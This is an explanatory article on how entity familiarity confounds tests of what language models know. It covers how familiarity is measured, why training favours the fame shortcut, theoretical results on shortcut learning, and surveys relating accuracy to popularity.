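# Entity familiarity as a confound in language models, and how to test with the confound broken

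## How a familiar name can stand in for knowledge

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. From the trillions of words in its training data, it learns facts about people, places, films and companies. It also learns to recognise their names, some strongly and some barely at all. The names it recognises strongly are usually the ones it has learned facts about. On most tests, a model that responds only to how familiar a name is can therefore look like one that has learned the fact, or one that can detect whether it has learned it.

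Two questions show the difference between familiarity with a name and knowledge of a fact about it. The first asks who taught Diego Maradona in his first year at primary school. Maradona's name is common in the training text, but hardly any of that text mentions the teacher, so a model almost certainly lacks the answer. The second asks where a hypothetical minor nineteenth-century botanist was born. The botanist appears on half a dozen web pages, all copies of one short biography. The name is close to new, but the model may have learned the birthplace because every page that mentions the botanist gives it. The model should decline the first question and answer the second, but it will do the opposite if it relies on how familiar the name is.

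Something like both situations occurs in real training runs. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia, with mentions of some seven million entities marked, and tracked which facts the models learned and forgot. Their one-billion-parameter model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared in ten passages or fewer, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared in a thousand or more.

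An *entity* is any named thing that a question can be about. *Entity familiarity* is how strongly a model recognises the name, which depends mostly on how often the name appeared in training. Researchers usually estimate familiarity from outside the model, using the entity's *popularity*, or fame, most often measured by views of its Wikipedia page. Here, saying that a model *knows* a fact means only that it gives the right answer without help and not by luck. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

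### One cause, two effects

Familiarity and knowledge go together because both come from exposure, which is how often the training text mentions the entity. Each mention makes the name easier to recognise and also tends to include some fact the model can learn. On this account, recognising a name predicts knowing facts about it but doesn't cause that knowledge, so making a name more familiar without supplying facts would not teach the model anything about the entity.

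The link between exposure and knowledge is well supported. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that accuracy rose with the popularity of the subject for almost every type of question tried, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. Both findings are correlations, whereas the link between exposure and a preference for certain names has been tested in experiments that change the exposure and measure the effect.

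Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models and asked them which of two countries is larger. The corpus they drew on mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million, though Brazil is about fifteen times as large. Early in training, the models picked the name that had appeared more often. This tendency weakened when the researchers evened out how often each country appeared. Picking the more familiar country is a reasonable rule of thumb because it is often the larger one. Across 215 countries and territories, mentions and land area correlate at 0.62 on logarithmic scales.

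*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a second, more tightly controlled experiment. It continued a model's training on 4,000 sentences about a set of people, always with the same number of sentences per person, and varied only how often each person appeared alongside a particular institution. In the test, both candidates' biographies mentioned that institution, so it could not settle the answer, but the uneven exposure still shifted the model's preference between the names. The experiment varied exposure to a pairing of name and institution, not to the name itself, but it shows that frequency alone can influence a choice between people.

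*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models accept the same fact stated in either direction, using symmetric relations such as being siblings or sharing a border. The model OLMo2-13B agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. The same preference for the famous subject appeared across pairs that matched a frequently mentioned entity with a rarely mentioned one. The paper interprets this as uneven recognition of a single fact, which may be right. But the score counts "yes" answers to true statements, so a model that says "yes" more readily when a sentence opens with a famous name would produce the same pattern without recalling anything.

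In statistics, a *confounder* is a variable that influences two others and so makes them move together. Here the confounder is exposure. Familiarity is a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for the thing one cares about. Its link to the right answer is a *spurious correlation*, meaning it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. A decision rule that relies on such a link is a *shortcut*.

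The literature is less precise about what the confound is. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "confound" to the popularity of an answer option, which is the familiar name itself. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) instead describes popularity as "a plausible common cause" of a model's internal familiarity score and its correct answers, which points back to exposure. So "the confound" can mean the cause or one of its two effects. It is clearer to call exposure the "confounder" and familiarity the "proxy", and to keep "the confound" for the fact that familiarity and knowledge move together in ordinary data. Breaking the confound then means choosing cases in which familiarity and knowledge differ.

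A formal version of the shortcut comes from a neighbouring field. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, study programs that choose which optimisation method to run. They split a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks:

y depends on z_spurious, given z_core.

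During use it carries none:

y is independent of z_spurious, given z_core.

Shortcut learning means relying on a spurious feature, z_spurious, to predict a target, y. For entity familiarity, y is whether the model can answer, z_spurious is how familiar the name is, and the core feature, z_core, is whatever trace the fact has left in the model. Familiarity helps in training only because the model detects that trace imperfectly. Treating familiarity as uninformative outside training is an idealisation, because it usually keeps some predictive value among the questions people really ask. This is one reason the shortcut can go unnoticed for so long.

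### A thousand invented questions

Suppose a detector has to judge whether a model knows the answer to each of 1,000 questions, based only on how famous the entity in the question is.

| Entity | Does the model know the answer? | Questions | Detector's verdict | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Yes | 425 | Knows | 100% |
| Famous | No | 75 | Knows | 0% |
| Obscure | Yes | 75 | Doesn't know | 0% |
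| Obscure | No | 425 | Doesn't know | 100% |

The detector is right 850 times out of 1,000. Someone who saw only this 85% accuracy might conclude that the detector had found some sign of knowledge inside the model.

The 850 questions on which fame gives the right verdict are *aligned examples*, and the other 150 are *conflicting examples*. Drawing 75 questions from each row gives a smaller set of 300, in which fame gives the right verdict exactly half the time. Fame therefore carries no information in this set, which makes it a *balanced test set*. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, use "balanced" in this sense, and want such a set because "surface cues can look like genuine knowledge". On the balanced set the same detector scores 50%, with 100% in two of the cells and 0% in the other two. The breakdown by cell distinguishes the detector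 from a coin toss, which would also average 50% but would score about 50% in every cell.

By contrast, a detector that actually detects whether the fact is present, and errs on 15% of questions regardless of how famous the entity is, scores 85% on both sets. The two detectors get the same score on the ordinary test.

Most real detectors will rely on a mixture of knowledge and fame, which can inflate their scores. One that is right on 95% of aligned examples and 60% of conflicting ones scores almost 90% on the original thousand questions, better than the honest detector, but only 77.5% on the balanced set. Scores can also change under a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in testing or use. If the shift swapped the proportions, so that 850 of the thousand questions were conflicting, the detector that relies only on fame would score 15%.

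*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted questions for the model LLaMA-3-8B into three bands by the subject's monthly page views. The model answered 5% correctly in the lowest band and 52% in the highest, where nearly half the questions ended in a hallucination. With equal numbers of questions from those two bands, a detector that used only fame would be right about 74% of the time. Of the four cells, obscure-and-known is the scarce one in this case, while famous-and-unknown is large.

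### How researchers measure familiarity

The measure closest to the definition is a count of how often the training text mentions an entity. Most developers do not publish that text, so researchers either train their own models or use models with open training data, such as the OLMo family. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed 7.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of training data for two OLMo models. The indexing took sixteen machines seven days. The counts are extremely uneven. In the corpus that He and colleagues searched, about two thirds of the English-named entities they looked up occur fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% occur more than 100,000 times.

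Counting mentions of an entity is hard because names are ambiguous and vary. "Buffalo" may be a city, an animal or a football team, and the team may also appear as "the Bills" or just "the team". Gottesman and colleagues combined Wikipedia's links with software that works out what each name or pronoun refers to. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved for an entity mentioned it. For plain text matching, that figure fell as low as 84% when the search used the entity's main name, and to 27% when it ignored capital letters and added every alias. The form of the name can matter too. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the frequency of an entity and the frequency of one particular form of its name often each predict accuracy with the other held constant.

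Page views avoid these problems. *When Not to Trust Language Models* adopted them in 2022 because counting mentions over billions of words was expensive and noisy, and the developers of models such as GPT-3 had not released their training data, whereas anyone can look up page views. The same measure can also be used for models with different training data, which is why Abdallah and colleagues used it for PopMCQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. However, page views record what readers look up, not what a model has read. They also measure interest in a whole entity rather than in any particular fact, and Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages naming both the subject and the answer tracks accuracy better. Lehmann and colleagues chose a broader measure, QRank, which its author describes on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia projects' public task tracker, as a ranking that adds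 up page views across all Wikimedia projects in all languages.

Other measures come from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. *Beyond Questions* (2026) counts the statements Wikidata holds about an entity. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines that count with page views, links, article length and other measures. Statement counts partly reflect how diligently editors have filled in the database, which can differ a good deal from how much people write about the entity. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) uses a similar measure, the number of facts in its database that point to an entity. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least fifteen such facts but occurred only once in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

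A different approach is to ask how probable the model itself finds the name. Abdallah and colleagues give the model the name with no question around it and average the log-probability of its tokens:

Fam(e) = (1/L) × Σ log P(tₗ | t₁, …, tₗ₋₁), summed over the L tokens of the name.

A name scores high when the model assigns it a high probability. Across 22 models, the reported mean rank correlation between this score and page views is 0.70, ranging from 0.51 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 in the largest. (The 22 published values average closer to 0.67.) This is good agreement, but name probability depends on spelling as well as familiarity, so an unknown person called John Baker may outscore a celebrated one with an unusual surname. Measures based on a model's internal activity have the same problem. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) warns that invented names are rare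 strings, and that rare tokens by themselves disturb the activations.

The most direct test is to ask the model about the entity and grade the reply. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, did this for 4,685 entities and 36 models. Their prompt gives a name and a short description, such as a job and a field, and asks the model to say what it knows or reply "unknown". A second model judges the reply and gives credit only for a specific, correct fact that the first model could not have guessed from the description. Invented people and products scored 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so fluent fabrication gets almost no credit. The question is deliberately open-ended because a model may recognise someone through one fact and not know another, and a quiz on the second fact would wrongly record the person as unrecognised.

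Even so, a name must be more than familiar to pass this test. If a model has encountered a name thousands of times but can produce nothing specific about it, the name counts as unrecognised. The shortcut is most harmful for names of this kind.

Li and Shi asked models which of two entities they recognised better. The resulting order matched measured recognition across the 36 models well, but the answers in effect reflected a name's fame rather than the model's own knowledge. Each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the other models knew a name, and had almost no relation to its own record on the entities it demonstrably knew.

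| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Page views and training counts, all 2,000 entities | 0.755 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| The same, least-mentioned half only | 0.10 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| The same, most-mentioned half only | 0.41 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Page views and name probability, 22 models | 0.70 (0.51 to 0.85) | Abdallah and colleagues |
| Model's pairwise popularity judgments and training counts, OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.795 | Mozafari and colleagues |
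| Models' self-reports and measured recognition | 0.83 | Li and Shi |

The top three rows are best read together, because Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 entities of each of five types and kept only the 200 least mentioned and the 200 most mentioned. Much of the 0.755 therefore comes from the difference between the two groups, and page views track training counts far less closely within either group. The researchers conclude that page views become unreliable for rare entities. Noise in the training counts may also weaken the correlation, although the larger model's pairwise judgments still correlated with those counts at 0.31 in the rare group. Either way, page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure names a model has seen more often.

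Page views can also be a poor proxy for a model's familiarity with an entity when they reflect the wrong readers. Brzezinka compared Polish Wikipedia page views for 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities with a familiarity score read from two models' activations. The two measures correlated at 0.57 in Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, but at 0.09 in Google's multilingual Gemma-4-12B.

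## Why training favours a shortcut, and why more of the same data keeps it

The detector in the invented example relied on fame alone. A trained detector would also have some access to the trace that a fact leaves in the model. Training would still favour using fame, because fame is useful evidence on the training data and a detector that ignored it would usually do worse there.

### The best predictor on the training data uses fame

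Suppose a detector receives two signals about each question, and each signal says either "knows" or "doesn't know". The first is fame, which is right on 85% of the training questions, as in the invented thousand. The second, the knowledge signal, is an imperfect reading of the trace and is right on 80%. Assume also that the model knows the answers to half the questions, and that the signals err independently, so among the questions it knows, or among those it doesn't, an error in one signal doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

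Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine them. A "knows" verdict from fame is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as likely on a known question as on an unknown one. For the knowledge signal the ratio is 0.80/0.20, or 4. Because the errors are independent, the ratios multiply and their (natural) logarithms add:

log-odds that the model knows = f × log(0.85/0.15) + k × log(0.80/0.20) = 1.73 f + 1.39 k

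Here f is the prediction from fame and k is the prediction from the knowledge signal, each +1 for "knows" and −1 for "doesn't know". *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that the best way to pool independent voters is to weight each by log(p/(1−p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right. In machine learning, the rule is called naive Bayes.

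Since 1.73 is larger than 1.39, the detector follows fame whenever fame and the knowledge signal disagree, so its verdicts are identical to those of a detector that uses only fame. The knowledge signal changes only the detector's confidence, which is 0.96 when the two agree and 0.59 when they disagree.

| Predictor | Training mix (fame right 85% of the time) | Balanced (50%) | Reversed (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
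| Best predictor for the training mix | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| Knowledge signal alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Training is working normally when it favours fame here. The signals disagree on 290 of the thousand questions, and fame is right on 170 of those. The usual training loss, the average of −log(probability given to the right answer), is also lower when a predictor uses fame. It is 0.50 with the knowledge signal alone and 0.32 with both signals.

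More data of the same kind would not help. A larger sample makes the detector's estimated weights more precise but doesn't change the values they settle on. The estimated weight on fame is 1.73 with either 100 or 10,000 examples, and only its standard error shrinks, from 0.28 to 0.03. If anything, a detector trained on the small sample is more likely to learn the better rule, because the knowledge signal comes out ahead of fame by chance in about 15% of samples of 100 and practically never in samples of 10,000.

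A better knowledge signal would help. If it were right 95% of the time, its weight would be log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, enough to override fame whenever the two disagreed. The detector would then score 95% on all three mixes, and accuracy alone would not reveal the shortcut.

Fame would still affect the detector's confidence. The detector assigns its verdict a probability of 0.99 when the entity's fame points to the same verdict and 0.77 when it points to the opposite one. Both figures are wrong on a balanced set, where the verdict is right 95% of the time in either case. A system that answers only when the detector gives at least a 0.8 probability that the model knows would decline every question about an obscure entity, including those the model could have answered.

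Which case is closer to real models depends on how often each signal is right. The earlier estimate of 74% for fame alone on LLaMA-3-8B gives fame a weight of only 1.05. A knowledge signal that is right 80% of the time would outweigh it, and fame would change only the confidence.

### When the true feature is perfect

Classifiers often rely on shortcuts even when the true feature is all they need. The standard example is a program that tells cows from camels. The animal's shape always gives the answer, but most training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the program fails on a cow in a desert. The weight log(p/(1−p)) does not account for this reliance on shortcuts. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, so fame should have no influence when the knowledge signal is perfect.

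In 2020 researchers could explain why models use a shortcut when the true feature is noisy or hard to learn, but not why they use one in easy cases like this. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, ruled out those explanations by studying a simple setting. They used linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The true feature was always sufficient to classify the examples. The shortcut took only two values, and within each class it had no relation to the true feature. Training still gave the shortcut weight, and they traced this to two properties of the data.

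One reason is *geometric skew*. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. On data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, it moves towards the max-margin solution, the smallest set of weights that places every example on the right side of the boundary with a fixed amount to spare. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, fitting more examples required larger weights. A classifier that uses only the true feature must fit every example with it. If the classifier also gives the shortcut some weight, the shortcut can fit the examples where it agrees with the label, leaving only the few conflicting ones to the true feature. This takes smaller weights overall, so the max-margin solution includes the shortcut.

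The size of the effect depends on a ratio, r: the size of the weights needed to fit the conflicting examples alone, divided by the size needed to fit all of them. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, then in the simplified form of the theorem its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

With r at 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the shortcut moves the classifier's output by at least 1.6. The hardest training examples had a margin of only about 1, so many classifications reverse. As r approaches 1, the upper bound on the weight falls to zero and the classifier stops using the shortcut.

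The theorem does not directly cover what happens as the data grow, because Nagarajan and colleagues took the growth of the weights as an observed fact and did not explain it. But if the required size grows as some power of the number of examples, r depends only on the share of conflicting examples, so ten times as much data with the same mix would leave r unchanged.

The other property is the *statistical skew*, which can arise even when the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut completely. At the start of training, every example pulls on the weights about equally hard. If a share p of the examples is aligned, the net pull on the shortcut's weight is proportional to p − (1−p), or 2p − 1, which is 0.7 when p is 0.85. Later steps could undo this, but by then the classifier fits most examples well and the pull from each has become very weak. After training for a time t, the shortcut's contribution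 relative to the true feature's is at most a constant times

log(p/(1−p)) / log t.

The numerator is the same log-odds weight as before, 1.73 for an 85% shortcut. The denominator makes longer training a poor remedy, since halving the bound requires squaring the training time.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with an aligned shortcut added and one with a conflicting shortcut. They then duplicated the aligned copies until these outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new images to fit, so the geometry stays the same, but the networks trained on the enlarged set still relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and photographs.

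### Memorising the exceptions

An *overparameterised* network, one with enough parameters to fit every training example, can reach zero training error and still rely on the shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that such networks can use the shortcut and memorise the examples that conflict with it.

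One of their tasks was to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender and blond men are rare. They weighted the training so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally, and measured error on the group with the highest error rate. On new photographs, this worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit the training set perfectly, even though the large networks had lower average error. A second task, telling waterbirds from landbirds against misleading backgrounds, showed the same pattern, with worst-group error of 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for the large ones. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

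Sagawa and colleagues explain this as a preference for memorising as little as possible. On the thousand questions, a detector that follows fame has to memorise 150 exceptions, and one that follows the knowledge signal, which is 80% accurate, has to memorise 200, so the preference favours fame. With a million questions the numbers are 150,000 and 200,000, and the preference still favours fame. If the knowledge signal were 95% accurate, it would leave only 50 exceptions per thousand, and the preference would reverse.

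They proved a version of this for linear models with noise features added only for memorising. The amount a model must memorise grows with the number of conflicting examples if it relies on the shortcut, but with the size of the whole training set if it relies on a noisy true feature. With enough noise features, the worst group's error is at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing, whereas a reweighted model without them can keep it below a quarter. The proof assumes extreme conditions, with at most one conflicting example in about 2,000 and a shortcut that is almost free of noise.

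The same reasoning led them to discard all but 3.4% of the celebrity photographs in the training set, leaving four groups of equal size, and to train a large network on what was left. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best model trained on the full set, so the large supply of aligned photographs had been part of the problem.

The tendency towards the max-margin solution, which both 2020 analyses rely on, can't fully explain why networks use shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that shortcuts can still dominate a network's decisions when the margin is controlled. It attributes this to availability, meaning that real shortcuts tend to predict the label less well than the true feature but are easier for the network to pick up.

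### A race between two features

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a theorem about how a neural network learns an easy shortcut and a harder true rule during training.

Each example is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, all either +1 or −1. The right answer is

y = −x₁x₂,

so y is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the "exclusive or" function, or XOR. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is any use alone, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the right answer in a share 1 − λ of the examples and its opposite in the remaining share λ, which are the conflicting examples. A network can use x₃ directly, without combining it with anything. The other d − 3 numbers are noise.

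Training adjusts both layers of the network's weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step instead of the whole training set. Every batch is new, so more training steps also mean more data, and memorising examples doesn't help the network. The answers contain no errors, so a network that learned XOR would be right every time.

The theorem describes what happens as d grows, and it requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d. In other words, conflicting examples must become vanishingly rare. It also requires small starting weights, large batches, and a width and learning rate within certain ranges. Under these conditions, for a suitably large constant C, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 1/d^C at the end of training:

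accuracy on aligned examples ≥ 1 − 1/d^C

accuracy on conflicting examples ≤ 1/d^C

The first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0. The network ends up behaving almost exactly as if it used x₃ alone. Training lasts about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, or slightly fewer if the starting weights are not too small. A network needs roughly that many steps to learn XOR when there is no shortcut, so the shortcut prevents this network from learning XOR.

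The proof divides training into phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. Each neuron has a weight on x₃ and an output weight that determines which answer it supports. The two may start with opposite signs, and this phase brings them into line.
- **Phase Ib** is also brief. The weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar proportional rate, but from a push that is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply x₃ on nearly every example.
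- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The network now fits the aligned examples with a comfortable margin, so they produce little further learning. The weight on x₃ grows more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially weaker.

Training therefore favours the shortcut partly because the network learns it first. Once the shortcut accounts for nearly all the examples, very little error remains from which the network could learn the true rule.

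An equation from the analysis of Phase II connects this to the ideal predictor. If m is the average margin the shortcut produces, the weight on x₃ changes at each step by about

η × (weight on x₃) × (1 − λ − σ(m)),

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns a margin into a probability. Growth stops when σ(m) equals 1 − λ, which is to say when the network's confidence in the shortcut matches how often the shortcut is right. The margin at that point is log((1−λ)/λ). For λ = 0.15, this is once again 1.73.

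When conflicting examples are extremely rare, training ends before the weight reaches that point. When they make up a constant share of the data, the weight can overshoot and start to shrink, which gives the network a chance to learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence on this case. In simulations with d = 100, XOR was still suppressed at λ = 0.1, but with a large enough share of conflicting examples, several neurons learned it around step 500 and the network eventually classified both kinds of example perfectly. The network also kept the shortcut, with some neurons specialising in XOR and others in x₃.

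They also analysed an idealised single neuron, in which the true rule always overtakes the shortcut eventually. The true rule's growth rate is 2λ(1−λ) × log((1−λ)/λ), where λ is the share of examples that conflict with the shortcut. The rate is 0.44 when λ is 15% and 0.09 when it is 1%, so the true rule emerges about five times more slowly at 1%. This is an exception to the idea that more of the same data never helps, but it requires a true feature that predicts perfectly. With the 80% knowledge signal, even the ideal predictor keeps following fame.

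Such results depend on the set-up. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same training method. In its model, gradient descent on the whole training set at once favours shortcuts, while SGD on small batches favours the true features, because random variation between batches moves the network away from the shortcut. This model assumes that the network already contains separate parts specialised for different features, whereas in the XOR model the network has to build those parts and builds the shortcut first. Neither theorem shows which assumption better fits a large language model.

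### Unlimited data with too little variety

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest theoretical case in which more of the same data does not help. It studies a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind today's language models. A special trigger symbol appears twice in each sequence, and the model must predict the symbol after the second trigger, which is the same as the symbol after the first. The general solution is to find the earlier trigger and copy the symbol that followed it. But in every training sequence, the filler before the first trigger was exactly as long as the filler between the symbol to be copied and the second trigger. The model could therefore also succeed by copying the symbol at the halfway point, without looking for the trigger.

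Even with unlimited data, the outcome depends on how much the filler length ℓ varies from one sequence to the next. Kawata and colleagues measure this with a ratio,

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of sequences with filler length ℓ. If every sequence has the same length, R is 1. If lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common, R is about 0.14. Below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger symbols, the model learns the general rule. Above a second threshold of the same order, it learns the positional shortcut and fails on some sequences where the two stretches differ.

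In this task, variety alone is enough to keep the model from relying on the shortcut, even though no training example conflicts with it. Each length needs its own positional rule, so varying the lengths leaves less evidence for each rule, while every example still supports copying. Fame is probably harder to dilute in this way because it predicts accuracy on almost every type of question, so new types would mostly add evidence for the same shortcut. The proof also greatly simplifies training, using a single large gradient step for each of the model's two weight matrices.

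### Why a learner that generalises absorbs the correlation

The theorems so far concern which of two features a model ends up using. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), who also planted false correlations in training data, study how a shortcut affects a model's confidence in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. Their example is a surname ending in "kov", which suggests a Russian birthplace. A model that has learned this pattern may confidently give a Russian birthplace for someone it has never encountered. If the answer is wrong, a detector that looks for low confidence may miss the error.

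In their simplified world, each person is a random point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In the *correlation region*, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time. In the *noisy region*, the label is a coin toss, so a model can learn it only by memorising that point. The average label is therefore 0.98 or −0.98 in the correlation region and 0 in the noisy region.

The learner is kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new point from the labels of known points, with more influence for those that are more similar. The size of its output serves as its confidence. The detector marks an answer as a hallucination whenever this confidence falls below some threshold between 0 and 1. Ideally, the learner would be confident about the points it trained on and unsure about points it has never seen. Wang and colleagues prove results for three versions of it:

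- **With a penalty on complexity**, the output approaches the average label as the training set grows. The learner becomes confident about unseen points in the correlation region and stays unsure about its own training points in the noisy region, so the detector fails in both.
- **With an extremely narrow notion of similarity**, the learner memorises every training point and outputs zero everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, but the learner has generalised nothing.
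- **With exact fitting that still generalises**, which is possible under certain technical conditions, the learner reproduces every training label and yet approaches the average label elsewhere. This is perhaps the closest of the three to a large language model. Its confidence on unseen points in the correlation region approaches 0.98, so any fixed threshold below that lets the hallucinations through.

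In the two versions that generalise, more data of the same kind makes the output follow the correlation more closely and therefore does not improve the detector.

Much of this conclusion follows from the definition of "generalising" used here. A learner generalises if it approaches the average label, which contains the correlation. The theorem adds that memorising every training example does not remove the problem. It applies only to detectors that use the model's confidence in its answer. It doesn't rule out a detector that reads a separate signal of whether the model has seen a person before, which a model could in principle carry.

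The correlation in this model also differs from fame because a surname is evidence of *what* the answer is, while fame is evidence of *whether* the language model knows it. The same mathematics applies if the label stands for "knows" or "doesn't know", but the resulting error is then false confidence about the language model's own knowledge, not a wrong birthplace.

### What the simplified models leave out

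None of these results is about a full-sized language model. The XOR theorem covers two-layer networks, and its proof depends on inputs that are all +1 or −1. The kernel theorem applies to neural networks only when they are so wide that training barely changes their internal features, and much of what makes large models useful may come from features that do change. Most of the analyses also start from random or zero weights, whereas a detector built on a language model starts from features learned in pretraining, which could favour either signal from the start.

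Fame is also more complicated than the shortcuts in these theorems because it varies by degree and competes with other cues, such as question type or wording. LaBonte and Muthukumar list the case of several competing features as an open problem.

The log-odds calculation assumes that the two signals' errors are independent. They may not be, because both signals depend on exposure, so the knowledge signal is probably more reliable for famous entities than for obscure ones. This dependence would change the confidence figures, but the knowledge signal would still be weaker overall. In every hundred questions, there would still be 85 − 80 = 5 more that only the fame signal gets right than that only the knowledge signal gets right.

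The calculation also assumes that the quality of the knowledge signal stays fixed, which is the assumption most likely to be too pessimistic. A larger training set might teach a detector to read the trace better, raising its accuracy above 80% and shifting the balance away from fame. But the detector learns to read the trace from its errors, and because fame already gives the right answer on 85% of the examples, most of the useful errors are in the other 15%.

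## What surveys of existing models show about fame, accuracy and confidence

How much a detector gains from fame depends on how strongly fame and knowledge are correlated in real models. Surveys estimate this by asking existing models thousands of questions and comparing the answers with an outside measure of fame. Most find that accuracy rises with fame, but it is less clear why, or whether fame makes a model more confident when it is wrong.

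### Accuracy and the fame of the subject

The standard evidence comes from PopQA, a question set that *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced in 2022. Its roughly 14,000 questions cover sixteen types of fact from Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace. Of the ten models that answered from memory, GPT-3 did best, with 35% right. The correlation between a right answer and the logarithm of the subject's page views was roughly 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for one of the smallest models.

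Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with six billion parameters scored about 15% and the strongest GPT-3 model scored 19%.

The same researchers then used fame to decide when a model should look things up. They set a popularity threshold for each type of question. The model received a passage retrieved from Wikipedia when an entity fell below the threshold, and otherwise relied on memory. Although fame is a crude guide to what a model knows, GPT-3 reached 46.5% accuracy this way, against about 41% for the best method that treated every question alike.

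### Fame of the name or frequency of the fact

Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages naming both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views did. This also held in models trained on much more than Wikipedia. The joint count tracked accuracy better than counts of passages that mention only the subject or only the answer. Their own models reached 66% accuracy on PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but 7.4% on PopQA as a whole.

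This would be expected if models learn facts through repeated exposure. But the number of passages two names share only estimates how often the text states a fact, since the names can appear together for other reasons.

If fame predicts accuracy only because training text repeats facts about famous entities more often, it should stop predicting accuracy among facts that are repeated equally often. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Popular but Wrong*. They asked six models from 2023 and 2024 who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer, which they call co-occurrence.

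The reported figures are partial correlations, which measure how closely two variables move together after controlling for others. The method ranks every variable, uses regression to predict the rankings of the two variables being compared from the controls, and correlates the prediction errors. For accuracy, the three predictors are the subject's popularity, the right answer's popularity and co-occurrence, and each figure controls for the other two.

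Fame still predicts accuracy to some extent under these controls. On films, the subject's popularity and co-occurrence predict it about equally well, with partial correlations averaging 0.25 and 0.26, and popularity is ahead in two of the six models. On songs, the averages are 0.16 for popularity and 0.31 for co-occurrence. Ni and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence is much the stronger predictor on both, but the film results don't support this.

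It doesn't follow that fame has an effect of its own, because the control is imperfect. With a single control C, the partial correlation between fame F and accuracy A is

r(F, A given C) = (r_FA − r_FC × r_AC) / √((1 − r_FC²)(1 − r_AC²)).

Suppose a model's true exposure to a fact correlates at 0.6 with fame, 0.5 with accuracy and 0.6 with the Wikipedia count, and nothing else connects those three. Then fame correlates at 0.30 with accuracy and 0.36 with the count, and accuracy correlates at 0.30 with the count. The partial correlation between fame and accuracy, controlling for the count, is 0.22, so fame would seem to matter even though it contributes nothing. Ni and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so their counts may well be this rough a measure of exposure.

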